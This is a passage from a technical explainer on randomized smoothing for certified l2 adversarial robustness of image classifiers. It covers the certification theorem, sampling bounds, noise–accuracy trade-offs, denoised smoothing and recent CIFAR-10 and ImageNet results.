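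The probability of the half-space is easy to calculate, because only the noise along δ matters and this is a single normal number with standard deviation σ. The flat surface starts at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre, and the move brings the centre closer by ‖δ‖. The label "frog" therefore keeps a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, "frog" keeps at least 87% of the votes after a move of 0.3, at least 63% after a move of 0.5, and could lose its majority at 0.58.

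The radius is the same expression that Ford and colleagues used to convert an error rate in noise into a distance. They had to assume a flat boundary, so they obtained an estimate for the network itself. In randomized smoothing, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius is a guaranteed lower bound on the smoothed classifier's distance to its boundary. If f is linear with two labels, g and f are identical and the radius equals the exact distance to the boundary.

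Another proof of the theorem uses the score Φ⁻¹(P(f(x + z) = c)), which changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. The score therefore has a known Lipschitz bound even when f has none. In the example, the score starts at 2.33 and falls by at most 4 per unit, so it stays positive within a distance of 0.58. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that such limits on the smoothed probability hold for every network design and every input.

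### Why the guarantee is for the l2 norm

Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so the largest possible loss of probability depends only on the Euclidean length of the attacker's move.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote probabilities alone can't justify a certified region larger than this l2 ball. For any change to x longer than R, the worst-case half-space classifier has the same vote probabilities at x, but its smoothed label changes. Knowing more about f could justify a larger region.

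By the earlier inequality between the norms, an l2 guarantee of radius R only covers l-infinity changes of up to R/√d, which shrinks as the dimension d grows. For R = 0.58, that is 2.7/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and less than 0.4/255 for an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels. Covering the usual 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and about 12.2 on ImageNet. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), this conversion still gives state-of-the-art certified l-infinity robustness, which suggests that the l-infinity problem is hard.

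Cohen and colleagues argue that smoothing can certify a larger l2 radius for larger images because they tolerate more noise. The radius needs to grow because a fixed l2 length is a smaller change in a larger image, and the formula for the radius has no d to account for this. Suppose we enlarge a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 by copying each pixel into a 4 × 4 block. A classifier that first averages each block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so it can handle four times the σ with the same accuracy and certify four times the radius. Enlarging the image also multiplies the l2 length of any change by four, so the new radius covers the enlarged versions of the same changes.

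### The square root of d again

With σ = 0.25, the base classifier must recognise 99% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image for the certified radius to be 0.58. The noise has a typical length of σ√d = 13.9, about 24 times that radius. It changes each pixel value by a root-mean-square average of 64 grey levels, which makes a photograph look very grainy.

In general, the noise is longer than the radius by a factor of √d/Φ⁻¹(p). The same √d limits the sphere estimate. An attacker who moves the image by 0.5 adds only about 0.13% to the expected squared length of the total change. But the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 along the attacker's direction, so the same move is two standard deviations. The certified radius depends on the noise along that one direction and is therefore a small multiple of σ.

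Han and colleagues point out that the vote shares of a smoothed classifier are a measure of average-case robustness. Gaussian noise is nearly uniform on a sphere of radius σ√d, so the vote at σ = 0.25 is almost the same as a count over random points on a sphere of radius 13.9. The published sphere estimate uses a radius such as 0.5, which corresponds to σ = 0.009. If 1,000 Gaussian copies at that noise level all get the same label, the smoothed classifier is certified, with 99.9% confidence, only up to a distance of about 0.022. Certifying a distance of 0.5 from random points requires sampling them much farther away than 0.5.

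### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. Their standard settings use two batches and an error probability of α = 0.001:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p that is valid with 99.9% confidence.
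4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second batch has to be new because the label that wins a small vote is more likely to be overrepresented in it by chance, and reusing those copies would inflate the bound. A wrong candidate doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because its count in the second batch will almost certainly be too low and the procedure will abstain.

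Step 3 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*). This is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of exactly 0.1%. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the bound is 0.989 and the radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.57, slightly below the 0.58 for a known p of 0.99. If 99 of only 100 copies get the label, the bound drops to 0.911 and the radius to 0.34.

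The number of samples also limits the radius. If all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n), which is about 1 − 6.9/n for α = 0.001. The radius therefore can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), even for a base classifier that gives every input the same label.

| Noisy copies | Largest radius | Largest radius for σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
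| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Ten times as many noisy copies add only about half a σ to the certified radius, and a radius of 5σ would take roughly 24 million copies. Increasing σ is therefore the only practical way to certify large radii.

The certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that get the correct label and a radius of at least ε. One minus this share is an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's corrupted-instance risk on the test set, apart from the small chance of a false certificate. The label must be correct because a certificate only shows that a prediction is stable, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

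### How much the remaining uncertainty matters

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so the expected number of false certificates in a test set of 10,000 images is up to ten. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales up networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses that need absolute guarantees, and that a stricter confidence level would require a much larger number of noisy copies.

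The first point is fair if "absolute" is meant literally. The second is weaker than it sounds, because lowering α reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 copies, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius that can be certified from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. In the example with 99,000 matching copies, the radius stays at 0.57 to two decimal places. Cohen and colleagues also found in their ImageNet experiments that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

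### What smoothing costs

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f. Suppose f mislabels a region of radius 0.01 at a distance of 0.05 from a photograph. Noise with σ = 0.25 almost never lands there, so the region has almost no effect on g, which may have a large certified radius at the photograph. But an attacker who finds the region can still make f fail. Users benefit from the certificate only if they deploy g, which takes a vote over many passes through the network for each prediction.

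Prediction takes much less computation than certification. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure classifies n noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label if a statistical test shows a clear enough lead. Otherwise it abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can often make the procedure abstain, without changing the smoothed classifier's true label, by moving the image until that label has only just over half of the votes.

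Certification with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics card from 2018. At 15 seconds each, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 42 hours. Newer systems are not necessarily faster, because they use bigger networks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 14 seconds per image on a much newer card with only 10,000 copies.

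Lin and colleagues try to avoid most of this computation. They approximate the network as linear near the image, derive an approximate distribution of its outputs under noise, and sample from that distribution instead of running the network on noisy images. They report nearly ten times less computation per image, speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices, and higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing. However, the confidence bound then applies only to the approximate distribution. If the base classifier behaves differently in noise, the radius may be too large, and drawing more samples from the approximation would not reveal the error. Han and colleagues' formulas have the same weakness, but are meant for understanding models, not for certifying them.

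### Noise and accuracy

A larger σ allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. Sun and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 for a fixed pair of networks, with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The table gives certified accuracy, which at radius 0 is the share of images classified correctly without abstaining.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
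| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros appear because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 in the first row and 1.6 in the second. No row is best at every radius, so whoever deploys the classifier must decide in advance which radii matter.

One remedy is to choose σ separately for each image, but this invalidates the proof, because an attacker's change to the image could also change σ. Sun and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. They use a second smoothed network to choose σ and to certify that the choice is stable. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities are added together. Certification takes about 60% longer.

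Their system beats an earlier method with image-dependent noise at most radii, but it compares less well with fixed noise. On ImageNet, it certifies 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 certifies 64.4% and 52.4% at the first two radii, and a fixed σ of 1.0 certifies 24.0% at the last. The advantage of their approach is that one system does reasonably well at all three radii.

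### Making the base classifier work in noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary network labels heavily noisy images almost at random, so its certified radii are small or zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ as in smoothing. Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy falls sharply for networks trained without noise.

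Alternatively, a denoiser can remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it, a method called denoised smoothing. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together form another base classifier. PixelDefend, the image-cleaning defence that Uesato and colleagues broke, had no such proof. In 2022, Carlini and others proposed using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such models learn to estimate the noise in an image, and a single denoising step is enough here.

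The cleaned images differ slightly from real photographs because the diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the distance between the cleaned image and the original grows with σ. They therefore use PGD-like steps to search for noise that leaves the cleaned image hardest to classify, and train the classifier on these images. The certificate still uses ordinary random noise.

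### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest certified l2 accuracies on ImageNet among the recent results here. The table compares them with two earlier methods.

| l2 radius on ImageNet | Noise training, ResNet-50 (2019) | Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (2022) | Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
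| 1.5 | n/a | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

At a radius of 1.0, the smoothed classifier's corrupted-instance risk is provably at most about 36% on the images tested. The 20-step attack run by Rossolini fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on almost every image at that radius. Much of the progress since 2019 probably comes from better networks, because the 2025 system uses a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a transformer with 87 million.

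Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so a figure of 74% has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. They call their results state of the art, but their one-point lead at a radius of 2.0 is a difference of one image. The 2019 figures come from 500 images, with ten times as many noisy copies of each.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500 images and a 110-layer residual network as the base classifier. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains the base classifier on attacks against the smoothed classifier, is still better at the two smaller radii.

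| l2 radius on CIFAR-10 | Noise training (2019) | SmoothAdv (2019) | Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.0% | 74.9% | 69.6% |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 63.4% | 62.8% |
| 0.75 | 32.0% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| 1.0 | 22.0% | 39.6% | 46.6% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues kept the base classifier the same size for all smoothing methods to make the comparison fair, so a larger classifier might do better.

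At the usual radius of 0.5, the best certified accuracy in this table is about 63%, whereas the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues classifies 86% of the test images correctly under attack. These numbers bound the risk of two different classifiers. The true risk of the certified classifier could be anything up to about 37%, and that of the transformer could be anything from 14% up. The certificate must hold even for the worst base classifier consistent with the votes, and real networks are probably less vulnerable than that.
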